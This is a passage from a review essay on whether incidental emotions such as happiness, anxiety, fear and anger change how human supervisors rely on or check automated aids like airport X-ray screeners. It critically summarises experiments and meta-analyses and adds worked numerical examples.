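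On this view, the clip changes people's mood, mood changes how much they like and trust the aid, and liking and trust change how much they rely on it. Merritt randomly assigned only the clip, so the experiment could support causal claims about the clip's effects but not about the effects of mood, liking or trust. People who reported more happiness may have been cheerful by temperament, and cheerful people may like new gadgets. People may also have liked the aid because it tended to agree with them, which would have made them seem to rely on it more even if liking had no effect. To show that liking itself changes reliance, an experimenter would have to manipulate it separately, for example by giving the same aid a friendly or an abrupt manner.

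An effect that works through several steps tends to be small. Suppose that a happy film clip raises liking for a machine by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of liking raises reliance on it by 0.3. If mood affects reliance only through liking, the clip raises reliance by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment comparing two groups would need almost 2,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Mood could therefore clearly change what people say about a machine with hardly any visible change in how much they rely on it.

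Merritt suggests that liking a new system may be key to relying on it appropriately, and that employers could increase liking by improving people's moods. As with anxiety, though, accepting more recommendations of every kind would help only screeners whose overrides are mostly wrong.

Other X-ray experiments only partly support this pattern. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants who liked one adviser more relied on it more in the first half of the task, consistent with the earlier result for liking. But trusting one adviser more did not predict later reliance, as the earlier result for trust would suggest it should. The link from mood to trust is also in doubt, because *Emotional Tides in the Sea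 of Automation* (2026) found no significant relationship between induced emotions and either trust in an X-ray aid or reliance on it.

### Angry and happy drivers

Zieger and colleagues tested the effect of mood in a driving simulator. They first asked 48 college students, in three groups of 16, to write for 12 minutes about an event that had made them happy, an event that had made them angry, or what they had done the previous day. In the simulator, the car mostly drove itself while a small humanoid robot beside the student announced hazards and sometimes asked the student to take over. Students could refuse. Each student drove once with a robot that was always right and once with a robot that got one in every three pieces of information wrong.

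The writing task raised the angry group's average anger rating from 1.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale. The happy group's average happiness rating rose only from 3.93 to 4.40, which was not a statistically significant increase. The neutral group's happiness rating was higher than that, at 4.56, before they wrote anything. The experiment therefore tests the effect of anger reasonably well but provides little evidence about happiness.

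| | Angry | Happy | Neutral | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation | 4.97 | 4.61 | 4.75 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive trust (based on evidence of ability) | 4.68 | 4.38 | 4.62 | 0.61 |
| Affective trust (based on an emotional bond) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.27 | 0.33 |
| Times the driver complied with the robot | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 0.16 |

Neither compliance nor any of the three trust scales differed significantly between the groups. The angry group had the highest average on the general scale of trust in automation, the reverse of what this view predicts. Only two individual items differed, both from the affective trust scale. Angry students were less likely than the others to say they would feel a sense of loss without the robot. Happy students who had the reliable robot agreed more than neutral ones that both they and the robot had made an emotional investment in the relationship. Researchers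 who test many items separately should expect about one in twenty to reach significance by chance, so these two results are weak evidence for the effect in the paper's title.

The lack of an effect is weak evidence too. With 16 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation but would probably have missed anything much smaller. Zieger and colleagues also suspect that drivers thought every request to take over was urgent and obeyed whatever their mood. The compliance figures are puzzling as well, because the averages are three or higher although each drive included only three requests.

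The happy group did know less about what was happening on the road. When the experimenters paused the simulation to ask, happy students scored 52%, compared with 72% for angry students and 71% for neutral ones. Zieger and colleagues suggest that happiness distracts people. But the writing task had raised this group's happiness by less than half a point, which seems too little to explain a gap of about 20 percentage points. The groups were so small that the happy one may have included less observant drivers by chance.

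### Feelings that the machine causes

Two other studies that seem to bear on mood and trust mainly concern integral emotion, which here means emotion caused by the machine itself. If a supervisor distrusts a machine because it is frightening, that doesn't show that fear about something else would have the same effect.

Kraus and colleagues studied people who were about to use an automated car for the first time. At a driving simulator in Ulm, 47 participants rated how anxious they felt, learned about the system, drove with it for about five minutes and then rated their trust in it. Those who had felt more anxious tended to trust the system less (r = −0.40). With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.13 and −0.62.

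Kraus and colleagues interpret this as anxiety about meeting an unfamiliar machine. However, participants rated their anxiety before the experimenters introduced the system, so someone worried about an exam would have scored as anxious too. The ratings probably mix integral and incidental anxiety in unknown proportions. They also partly reflect personality. Participants with low self-esteem were much more anxious (r = −0.61) and trusted the system less. The published correlations imply that among people with the same self-esteem, the correlation between anxiety and trust would shrink to about −0.24, too weak to be statistically significant in a group of 47.

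The same participants rated their positive and negative feelings in general, which is closer to what people usually mean by mood. Those in better moods trusted the system slightly more (r = 0.23) and those in worse moods slightly less (r = −0.11), as the mood view predicts, but neither correlation was significant. The study didn't measure reliance, because the experimenters told everyone when to switch the automation on.

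Bernardo and Seva (2023), in *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust*, measured both trust and reliance. They asked 143 people to identify the species in 25 photographs with the help of an image classifier that explained its answers. Participants could accept each answer or give their own, and on every trial they rated their trust in the AI and the emotions its explanation had caused. People who felt interested, surprised or pleased trusted the AI more (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) and relied on it slightly more (0.12). People who felt happy, confident or secure trusted it more (0.19) but did not rely on it significantly more. Fear, anger, suspicion and nervousness had almost no relationship with trust or reliance.

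Bernardo and Seva conclude that emotions can calibrate trust and reliance. But they did not induce emotions, so a good explanation may have pleased people and separately given them a reason to accept the answer. One of their emotion groups includes feeling "trusting", so its link with trust is nearly circular. They also counted how often people accepted the AI's answers but did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so they cannot show that reliance came to match the AI's accuracy.

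The two studies' results also differ on unpleasant feelings. Anxiety was associated with lower trust in the automated car, but nervousness about the image classifier's explanations made no difference. This may be because a car can injure the person who trusts it, while a wrong answer about a plant does no harm. Airport screening is more like using the car in this respect, though the danger is mostly to other people.

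### Recommendations and defaults

Mood might also change how often people accept recommendations without changing their trust. Yen and Chuang (2008), in *The effect of incidental affect on preference for the status quo*, found that people in good moods were more likely to choose the option that left things as they were, and people in bad moods were less likely to. In those choices, that option was also the default, the one that takes effect if a person does nothing. Shevchenko, von Helversen and Scheibehenne (2014) separated the status quo from the default in *Change and status quo in decisions with defaults*.

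The researchers recruited 336 people online and analysed the answers of 313. Participants either counted trees in photographs or labelled pictures of buildings. They then watched a three-minute clip that was funny, sad or neutral, and chose whether to continue the same task or switch to the other. By default, one group kept the same task and another switched, unless they ticked a box. A third group had no default.

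The default itself had a very large effect. Among people who had seen the neutral clip, 83% kept the old task when that was the default and 87% switched when switching was the default. Mood had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the type of default (p = 0.03 for the interaction). Happy people were more likely than sad people to follow a default that kept the old task, and less likely to follow one that changed it. According to the feelings-as-information theory, a good mood suggests that all is well, so happy people should have followed either default more readily. Shevchenko and colleagues prefer to explain the result by mood maintenance, the idea that happy people avoid changes that might spoil their mood while sad people welcome changes that might improve it.

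The evidence for this is thin. The effect of mood was significant only when the default was to switch, and neither happy nor sad people differed significantly from neutral ones under either default. The overall statistical model was not significant either (p = 0.11). In a separate experiment for his dissertation, *The Influence of Mood on Decision-Making* (2018), Shevchenko also found that participants avoided watching unpleasant online film clips more often than pleasant ones, so those who do watch a sad clip may not be typical.

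Whether this applies to automated recommendations depends on how the workplace handles them. An all-clear is a default if the bag moves on automatically unless the screener stops the belt, but it is only advice if the screener has to press a button to accept it. People may treat the two alike, however. Shevchenko and colleagues mention evidence that people interpret defaults as recommendations from whoever set them. *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* (2025) found that defaults changed what people paid attention to and made the default option seem more valuable. This boost had only limited effects when the default was practical rather than enjoyable, so it may matter little for an all-clear, which is purely practical.

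If recommendations do work as defaults, the two explanations lead to different predictions about a cheerful screener. If cheerfulness increases trust in the aid, the screener would accept more all-clears and more alarms. If it increases the wish to avoid change, the screener would accept more all-clears, which let the bag carry on, but fewer alarms, which mean stopping the belt and starting a search. The second pattern is more dangerous because the screener would miss more weapons both by accepting false all-clears and by overriding correct alarms. These two changes could cancel out in the overall override rate, but an experiment could tell the explanations apart by counting overrides of alarms and all-clears separately.

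But mood maintenance may matter less at an airport than it did online. Shevchenko and colleagues expect sad people to welcome a change only if they hope it will cheer them up. Switching from counting trees to labelling buildings offers some relief from boredom, but few screeners would expect searching a suitcase to improve their mood.

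## The view that fear and anger change which choice looks safe

Emotions might change how supervisors judge the danger, rather than how they judge themselves or the machine. If fear makes every bag seem more likely to hold a weapon, the screener whose child is in hospital should accept more alarms and override more all-clears, and anger should have the opposite effect. On the two earlier views, self-doubt should make the screener accept more recommendations of both kinds, and a bad mood should make them accept fewer. Nearly all the evidence comes from research on risk in general, in which participants received no advice.

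### How fear and anger could change judged risk

The view rests on the appraisal-tendency framework, which the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed in 2000. According to the framework, fear leads people to see even unrelated events as uncertain and hard to control, while anger leads them to see such events as certain and controllable. A frightened screener would see a weapon as another thing that could turn up without warning, and an angry one would feel in control.

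A theory based only on how pleasant an emotion feels would predict that fear and anger both make people gloomy about risks. The framework predicts opposite effects. It also predicts that angry people judge risks much as happy people do, because happiness brings certainty and control too. (Certainty may also affect how carefully people think, which is the basis of a separate view.)

*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) argues that certainty and control explain only part of anger's effect on perceived risk, and that this effect may be strongest when taking the risk could right a wrong or deter another one. A screener who is angry about an argument at home can't right a wrong by letting a bag through, so their anger may have less effect than it would in a confrontation with the person who caused it.

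### A worked example

Suppose that missing a threat counts as a loss of 100 and searching a harmless bag counts as a loss of 3. If the probability of a threat is p, the expected loss is 100 × p for letting the bag through and 3 × (1 − p) for searching it. Searching has the lower expected loss when p is above 3/103, or roughly 0.03.

Now suppose the aid can give an all-clear, a weak alarm or a strong alarm, and that the true probability of a threat is 0.02 after an all-clear, 0.025 after a weak alarm and 0.05 after a strong one. A calm screener who knows these figures accepts the all-clear and the strong alarm but overrides the weak alarm, because 0.025 is below the threshold. The table shows what happens if fear doubles the screener's estimate of each probability and anger halves it.

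| | Calm | Afraid | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-clear | 0.02, accepts | 0.04, overrides | 0.01, accepts |
| Weak alarm | 0.025, overrides | 0.05, accepts | 0.0125, overrides |
| Strong alarm | 0.05, accepts | 0.10, accepts | 0.025, overrides |
| Overrides | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bags searched | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The calm screener and the frightened screener each override one recommendation, but they override different ones, so the calm screener searches one bag and the frightened screener searches three. A manager who only counted overrides would wrongly conclude that fear had no effect. Anger does change the count, from one override to two.

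The count stays the same only because the example has one bag of each kind. Out of 1,000 bags, the aid might give 900 all-clears, 80 weak alarms and 20 strong ones. The calm screener would then override 80 recommendations, the angry one 100 and the frightened one 900. The same change in judged risk can therefore leave the override rate unchanged or change it greatly, depending on how often the aid gives each recommendation.

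The 1,000 bags would contain 21 threats on average, far more than any real airport sees. The calm screener would miss 20 of them and search 19 harmless bags, at a total cost of 2,057. The angry screener would miss all 21, at a cost of 2,100. The frightened screener would miss none but search 979 harmless bags, at a cost of 2,937. By these costs, the frightened screener does worst despite catching every threat. If the true cost of a missed threat were 1,000, searching every bag would be the right policy, and the frightened screener would do better than the calm one.

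Fear could also change the screener's attitude to risk without changing their beliefs. A screener who still believes that 2% of cleared bags hold a threat, but now dreads a miss twice as much, gives a miss a weight of 200. The threshold falls to about 0.015, and the screener again searches all three bags. If anger instead halves the dread, the threshold is about 0.057 and the screener searches none. These overrides are the same as when emotion changes the judged probability, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from decisions alone. They would also have to ask participants how likely they think a threat is.

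The example also depends on fear making a weapon seem more likely. Fear might instead make an error by the aid seem more likely. After an all-clear, these amount to the same thing, because the aid is wrong only if the bag holds a weapon. But after an alarm, the aid is wrong only if the bag is harmless, so a screener who was afraid of machine error in general would override more alarms as well as more all-clears, as the mood view predicts. The framework does not specify which of the two risks a frightened screener will exaggerate.

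### The original studies and the replication

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, tested the framework in four studies. They reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The first three studies compared people by how fearful or angry they usually were, and the fourth induced the emotions. Both methods showed the same opposing patterns, and Lerner and Keltner concluded that appraisals of certainty and control accounted for them.

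The studies became influential, but some of the evidence was weak. The first had only 75 participants, and the third had 118, chosen because they scored high on one emotion and low on two others. Some p-values in those two studies were 0.055 and 0.08, which Lerner and Keltner justified by using one-tailed tests.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans recruited online. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before they collected any data. The final version appeared online in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in December 2025. The results support the framework for overall optimism about risk but not for risk preference, the willingness to choose a riskier option. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review of an earlier version,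 titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

Participants answered questionnaires about how angry, fearful, happy and hopeful they generally were. They also rated their own chances of experiencing 23 events, such as a heart attack or a good job offer, compared with people of the same age and gender. Lu and colleagues measured risk preference by asking them to choose between a safer and a riskier programme for dealing with a pandemic. The 2024 manuscript gives the following coefficients, each showing the difference in the answer, in scale points, associated with a one-point difference in one emotion when the other two stay the same.

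| | Anger | Fear | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Optimism about good events | 0.68 | −0.19 | 0.41 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| Preference for the riskier programme | 0.42 | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.14 |

The first row matches the framework's prediction that anger resembles happiness and differs from fear. But the result for anger comes entirely from good events. Angrier people thought they were more likely than others to win an award or double their income, but also more likely to get cancer or have a car stolen. For bad events, anger had almost the same coefficient as fear, as a theory based on pleasantness would predict. A weapon in a bag is a bad event, so these results give no reason to think an angry screener would underestimate the threat. If anything, they suggest that both anger and fear would make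 a weapon seem more likely.

The same problem affects another result that seems to support the framework. Under the framework, emotion should matter most for events that are ambiguous in how certain or controllable they seem, and the coefficient for anger was 0.51 for ambiguous events and 0.10 for the others. When the researchers sorted the events again by their own participants' ratings, the gap widened, with coefficients of 0.63 and 0.04. However, six of the seven events in the new ambiguous group were good ones, such as public recognition and marrying someone wealthy, so ambiguity may have had little to do with the difference.

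Hope provided a further test. It is pleasant but, according to the appraisal theory behind the framework, brings little certainty or control, so hopeful people should judge ambiguous events as fearful people do. Instead, they were more optimistic. Lu and colleagues suggest that hope may be too complicated an emotion to fit the scheme. They may be right, but the result also weakens the claim that fear and anger differ because of certainty and control.

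The results on risk preference were more mixed than the published abstract suggests. Angrier people preferred the riskier programme, as predicted, but more fearful people showed no significant difference. Even for anger, the simple correlation with risk preference was only 0.10, below the 0.12 that the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect worth detecting.

Participants in the study by Lu and colleagues seem to have shown the usual framing effect, taking more risks when a problem describes deaths than when it describes lives saved. Their preference for the riskier programme averaged 3.61 on a six-point scale when the problem described deaths and 2.80 when it described lives saved. Lu and colleagues found no framing effect and therefore advise caution about these choices. Their test seems to have missed the difference because it estimated the effect for someone who scored zero on every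 emotion scale, which was impossible. If so, the task worked normally, and the failure to find an effect of fear deserves more weight.

A larger limitation for the screener's case is that the replication measured lasting traits rather than passing emotions. Only the fourth of Lerner and Keltner's studies induced emotions, and Lu and colleagues left it out because they thought it needed a well-controlled laboratory. They knew of no earlier published direct replication of any of the four studies. Participants also rated their own futures, and people who expect more than their share of bad luck won't necessarily think a stranger's suitcase is dangerous.

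### Does fear make people choose more cautiously?

Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, describe a consensus among researchers that fear reduces risk taking, citing Raghunathan and Pham (1999) among others. They then combined 136 results from 68 separate samples totaling 9,544 participants. On average, greater fear or anxiety went with less risk taking and higher estimates of risk (r = 0.22).

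This average mixes several kinds of study. The mean correlation was 0.30 in the ten samples that included people with anxiety disorders and 0.16 in the 28 samples in which researchers induced fear. The induced-fear samples are closest to the screener's case. With a correlation of 0.16, a frightened group and a neutral one would differ by about a third of a standard deviation. An experiment would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

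Wake and colleagues also analyzed risky choices and estimates of risk separately, and fear's mean correlations with the two were almost identical, at 0.21 and 0.22. Among the estimates, fear correlated about equally with how likely bad outcomes seemed (0.22) and how people valued them (0.23). So fear may make a threat seem more likely and also make missing it seem worse. In the worked example, either change alone would make the screener override the all-clear. A screener who experienced both would act as though the risk had grown even more.

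If fear and anger have opposite effects on risk taking, as the framework implies, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from neutral ones. But the mean correlation was smaller in comparisons with anger (0.20 across ten samples) than with a neutral state (0.29 across 23). The studies used different tasks and ways of inducing emotion, so this is only weak evidence against anger having the opposite effect to fear.

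The results also varied with the task. The mean correlation was 0.13 in simple gambles and 0.38 in a task where people earn money by inflating a simulated balloon that may burst. Tasks with real rewards produced larger correlations than tasks without them (0.31 against 0.14), which suggests that the effect would not disappear when a decision matters. Much of the variation remained unexplained. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023), which collected 114 results from 26 articles, also examined why experiments on emotion and financial risk disagree so much.

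*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022), a later meta-analysis of only experimental evidence, reached a different conclusion about fear. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, anger made people prefer risky and uncertain options, but there was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions affected their choices.

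The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. Wake and colleagues included studies of anxious temperament and anxiety disorders, and they counted estimates of risk as well as choices. Bartholomeyczik and colleagues looked at what people chose after an emotion unrelated to the choice. Fear might raise estimates of risk without changing many decisions, because a higher estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. If fear had raised the screener's estimates by 20% instead of doubling them, the estimate for the all-clear would have risen from 0.02 to 0.024, still too low to justify a search. The estimate for the weak alarm would have risen from 0.025 to 0.03, just enough to justify one. The screener would have accepted all three recommendations.

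The meta-analysis and the replication both suggest that anger increases risk taking, which fits the prediction that an angry screener will override more alarms. This does not show that anger makes threats seem less likely, and the replication suggests that anger doesn't have this effect. An angry screener may know that the bag could hold a weapon and be more willing to take the chance.

Whether anger has this effect may also depend on where the uncertainty comes from. In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012), angry participants took more risks than fearful ones when betting on gambles, but fewer when the outcome depended on another person. A screener whose X-ray aid misses 2% of weapons faces both kinds of uncertainty, because the aid's error rate resembles the odds of a gamble and the passenger may have hidden a knife. An angry screener might let the bag through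 when thinking about the error rate, but search it when thinking about the passenger.

### A horror film, a food scare and two bags of discs

Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, tested whether frightening experiences change people's choices and whether fear explains the change. They randomly assigned 186 students at the University of Nottingham to watch one of three videos. One was a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. Another was a scene from *The Shining* that raises fear without much anger or disgust. The third showed news footage of the BSE crisis of the 1990s, when people in Britain learned that eating infected beef could give them a fatal brain disease. Each student then wrote briefly about the video.

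The students then valued two lotteries that each offered £12 or nothing. In one, they drew a disc from a bag that they knew held ten blue and ten red discs. In the other, they did not know how many discs of each colour the bag held. For each lottery, they made 25 choices between playing and taking a guaranteed sum, which rose with each choice. The sum at which they switched from playing to taking the money showed how much the lottery was worth to them.

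The two lotteries help separate belief from risk attitude. With ten discs of each colour, everyone knows the chance of winning is 50%, so an emotion can hardly change how likely people think they are to win. If frightened people value that lottery less, their risk attitude has probably changed. When the mix is unknown, an emotion could also make people more pessimistic about the odds, or less willing to bet without knowing them. A screener who knows an aid's error rate faces something like the lottery with known odds, while one who has just received a new aid faces something like the lottery with an unknown mix.

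The table gives the average difference in value from the group that watched the documentary.

| | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Horror scene, all students | −£0.16 (p = 0.53) | −£0.42 (p = 0.11) |
| News footage, all students | −£0.48 (p = 0.07) | −£0.59 (p = 0.03) |
| Horror scene, men | −£0.49 (p = 0.18) | −£0.76 (p = 0.04) |
| News footage, men | −£0.91 (p = 0.03) | −£1.18 (p = 0.006) |

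The horror scene caused the most fear, but the news footage had the larger effect on choices. Both effects were stronger when the odds were unknown, which is consistent with emotion changing beliefs as well as risk attitude. This also suggests that an emotion might matter most while a screener is still learning how often a new aid makes mistakes.

With about 62 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the average size that Wake and colleagues found, so the weak results for the horror scene are not strong evidence against such an effect. Masters and colleagues' conclusion that only men are susceptible also calls for caution. Women's valuations barely changed, but for the horror scene, the effect on men was not significantly different from the effect on women. For the news footage, the difference was clear only when the odds were unknown.

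Masters and colleagues had also asked the students to rate 25 emotions at the start of the session, and at the end asked how far the video and the writing had prompted each one. Students who became more frightened did not also become more cautious. Among men who saw the horror scene, the change in fear had almost no relationship with how much they valued either lottery. A loss of pleasant, quiet feelings, such as calm, better explained the change in how they valued the lotteries, accounting for 96% of the scene's effect when the odds were known and 58% when they were not. None of the measured emotions explained the effect of the news footage.

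The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, partly because the sample was small. Because people rated their feelings after the lotteries, they may also have misremembered how they felt. Even so, the result exposes a gap in many earlier experiments. When a group that sees a frightening film reports more fear and then takes fewer risks, researchers tend to conclude that fear caused the caution, though the film may also have had other effects, such as making people less relaxed.

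Evidence from professionals is also uncertain. In an experiment published in 2015, investment professionals took fewer risks after thinking about a stock market crash, and the researchers attributed the change to fear. Masters and colleagues point out that two later teams failed to replicate the result, though with different kinds of participants. One of those teams made its participants more afraid but still found no difference in the risks they took.

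### When neither option is safe

In the worked example, searching the bag was safe and only letting it through carried a risk, but many supervisors face a risk whichever option they choose. Suppose a system recommends surgery for a patient who has a 4% chance of dying without it and a 3% chance of dying from the operation. A doctor whose fear doubles both estimates will see risks of 8% and 6%, and one whose anger halves them will see risks of 2% and 1.5%. Surgery looks safer to both doctors, so they will accept the recommendation, as a calm doctor would.

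An emotion can change this decision only by affecting one risk more than the other. If fear doubled only the judged risk of the operation, the doctor would compare a 6% risk from surgery with a 4% risk from doing nothing, and would override the recommendation. If it doubled only the judged risk of doing nothing, the doctor would accept the surgery with more conviction. The framework predicts that fear will make dangers seem greater, but it is less clear about which of two dangers will grow more. That may depend on which one the doctor is thinking about, or which one seems harder to control.

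The effect of a change in risk attitude is no easier to predict. A cautious person chooses a certain option over a gamble, but when both options are gambles, caution alone does not determine which one the doctor chooses. A doctor who dreads killing a patient might avoid the operation, while one who dreads standing by might insist on it.

The pandemic problem in Lu and colleagues' replication offers some evidence, because lives are at stake under both programmes. When the problem described the outcomes as deaths, more fearful people were no more likely to choose the safer programme (a coefficient of −0.05, not significant), while angrier people still leaned towards the riskier one (0.35). In the meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues, fear was also more weakly correlated with caution when choices involved losses (a mean of 0.14 across four samples) than when they involved gains (0.23 across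 18 samples). *Fear and Anger have Opposite Effects on Risk Seeking*, an experiment with money and pictures of faces, likewise reports its contrast between the two emotions for choices framed as gains.

The best evidence that fear makes people play safe comes from choices in which they could win something. Supervisors mostly choose between losses, such as a missed weapon and a delayed passenger, or a death on the operating table and a death from disease. This makes the view hard to apply to supervision, although four samples are too few to establish that fear has less effect on losses.

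### Lottery choices with a system's advice

None of these experiments gave participants a machine's recommendation. Schütze and colleagues (2023) came closer with a study that induced anxiety or happiness, had people choose between lotteries, and then gave them a system's advice. Only six people changed their choice.

Six changes are too few to show whether anxiety and happiness affected the use of advice differently. If the two groups were the same size and the emotions made no difference, all six changes would fall in the same group about 3% of the time, and a split of five to one or more extreme would occur about 22% of the time. Only a six-to-zero split could therefore have met the usual standard of significance. There may have been so few changes because participants were unwilling to follow a machine, or because the advice usually agreed with them.

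Lotteries are also a flawed model of screening because the best lottery for someone depends partly on how much risk they like, whereas an all-clear is right or wrong depending on what is in the bag. A person who rejects the system's choice of lottery may have a different taste for risk, so the task can show whether people follow advice but is poorly suited to measuring how well they tell good advice from bad.

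Counting changes of mind could also miss the effect that this view predicts. If fear raises the judged chance of a threat, it does so before the aid makes a recommendation. The frightened screener would first answer that the bag needs searching, and might repeat that answer after the aid clears the bag. The calm screener would first answer that the bag can go, and the aid would then recommend the same. Neither would have changed their answer, but the frightened screener would have overridden the aid and the calm one would have accepted its recommendation. An experiment testing this view therefore has to induce the emotion before the first answer and compare first answers between groups. Most of the experiments on anxiety and advice induced the emotion after the first answer, so they did not measure this effect.

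## The view that emotion changes how carefully people check

An emotion might change how much evidence supervisors look at before they decide, without changing their confidence, their trust in the machine or how much danger they see. The screener whose child is in hospital might look at the X-ray image for two seconds instead of eight and accept an all-clear that a longer look would have shown to be wrong. Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. One theory implies that frightened people examine evidence more closely, while research on stress suggests that they stop looking too soon. The experiments that recorded how people searched involved no machine advice, and the main study of arousal and AI advice tested how much advice people took but not how they checked it.

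### How less checking lets errors through

A supervisor's checking can change in three ways. They may open less of the evidence, such as by skipping the view of the bag from a second angle. They may look at it in a different order, reading the aid's verdict first, then examining only the part of the image it marks. Or they may stop sooner, at the first harmless explanation for a dark shape. Any of these changes can cause a screener to miss the evidence against a wrong all-clear, which is the weak form of automation bias.

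Supervisor B from the earlier example shows how much this can matter. B received 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and ended with 8 errors. Suppose that B had checked all 100 and now checks only half of them, and that each half contains 10 wrong ones. B might accept the other half unchecked, or go by a hunch and override one in five of them at random.

| | Checks all 100 | Checks 50, accepts the rest | Checks 50, goes by a hunch on the rest |
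|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Errors at the end | 8 | 14 | 20 |

If B accepts whatever they haven't checked, errors rise from 8 to 14. Self-doubt produced the same figures earlier, so an employer cannot tell from the record of decisions whether B checked properly and then deferred to the machine or never checked. If B goes by a hunch on those recommendations instead, the override rate stays at 20% but errors rise to 20, as many as if B had accepted everything. In both cases, B judges the recommendations they do check as well as ever and trusts the machine no more than before. To notice the change, an employer would have to record what B opened and for how long.

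People's decisions can move towards a machine's advice while their trust in it stays much the same, even without any change in emotion. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. None of their seven ratings of the AI, two of which concerned trust, changed detectably. The stocks had no correct ranking, so the experiment cannot show over-reliance, but it shows that a trust questionnaire can miss a change in how much people follow a machine's advice.

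Less checking is not always worse. In *A Process Tracing Approach to Understanding the Influence of Incidental Moods*, Gong (2021) explains that some researchers argue that simple rules which ignore much of the information can do as well as a full analysis, or better, if they suit the task. A screener with ten years' experience may recognise a hairdryer at a glance and gain nothing from a second view. The number of views a screener opens therefore measures effort, and researchers can tell whether that effort was enough only by looking at the screener's errors.

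### Why fear might lead to closer checking

In 2001, the psychologists Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton proposed that how carefully people think depends on how certain their emotions make them feel. People who feel certain, even about something unrelated, see less need for more evidence and take more shortcuts than people who feel uncertain. Anger and happiness come with a feeling of certainty and fear does not, so angry and happy screeners should check less than usual and the frightened screener should check more. The appraisal-tendency framework is based on similar appraisals, but it predicts how dangerous the bag will seem.

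Tiedens and Linton reported that people whose emotions carried certainty were more influenced by the expertise of a persuasive message's source and paid less attention to the quality of its arguments. If screeners see the aid as an expert, an angry screener should therefore accept its verdict without looking closely at the image. Yet in the earlier experiments on human advice, angry people gave advice less weight than others did. Both results could be right, because the advice in those experiments came from ordinary people, not experts, and the easiest shortcut may have been to keep one's own first answer. The theory predicts that certainty leads to a shortcut, but not which one, and in B's case the choice of shortcut made the difference between 14 errors and 20.

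The theory also treats anger and happiness alike, but the driving-simulator experiment offers little support for this. Only the happy students were less aware of what was happening on the road than neutral students were.

Feeling uncertain can even end a search early. In two experiments on estimation, people started from a rough figure of their own and adjusted it. Angry people adjusted further than frightened people, and disgusted people further than sad ones. One possible reason is that people who are unsure accept a wide range of answers and stop adjusting when they reach its edge. The second experiment found no such difference when the experimenter supplied the starting figure. A machine's recommendation is also supplied to supervisors, so emotion may not have this effect on how far they move away from it.

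The effect of emotion may also depend on what people are checking for. *Emotional Certainty and Health Communications*, a thesis on how people respond to health warnings, reports three studies in which emotions that carry uncertainty made people process a warning less well when the threat was highly relevant to them. The thesis argues that people at risk avoid information that might disturb their sense of security, and that certainty gives them the confidence to face it. Although a screener mostly looks for dangers to other people, a frightened screener who expects to be blamed for missing a knife might prefer not to recheck a bag that the aid has cleared.

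### Why fear might cut checking short

Checking uses working memory, which holds a limited amount of information while a person works with it. A screener comparing two views of a bag has to remember a shape from one while searching for it in the other. In a review of earlier research, Gong explains that intense emotions come with high arousal, which impairs working memory, and that intrusive thoughts take up attention. A screener who keeps thinking about the hospital has less capacity left to compare the two views.

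On this account, an emotion could disrupt checking whether or not it comes with a feeling of certainty. Wonderful news could disrupt it as much as terrible news. According to the review, the evidence that moods reduce capacity is stronger for positive moods than for negative ones.

In one of the anxiety experiments, participants who were slower on the Stroop task did not take more advice. This seems to count against this account, but the participants had only an adviser's estimate to consider and no further evidence to open, so a loss of mental capacity could hardly have made them check less.

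A 1987 experiment recorded how 101 students searched through the alternatives while solving decision problems on a computer. They had no time limit, and some were under stress. Those under stress were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they searched less systematically. How students scanned the alternatives was also related to whether their answers were correct. This is consistent with the view, but it doesn't prove that poor scanning caused the mistakes, because students who were better at the problems may also have been more systematic.

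Students performed no differently when they could control the source of the stress. Fear and anger differ partly in how controllable a situation seems, so this result suggests that stress may disrupt a search however people appraise the situation. But stress is broader than fear, and the students compared several alternatives, whereas a screener looks for evidence about one bag.

### Intensity and time pressure

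Both predictions could be right, depending on how frightened people are or how much time they have. Suppose a calm screener wants two views of each bag and needs two seconds for each view. A mildly frightened screener wants four views and, being slightly distracted, needs two and a half seconds for each. A badly frightened screener also wants four views but needs five seconds for each. If there is no time limit, both frightened screeners see four views and the calm one sees two. If each bag gets only five seconds, the calm and mildly frightened screeners each see two views, and the badly frightened one sees only one.

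Under time pressure, wanting to check more can therefore lead people to check less well. Time pressure may also add to the strain, and keeping track of the time takes up attention. However, a deadline can also energise people.

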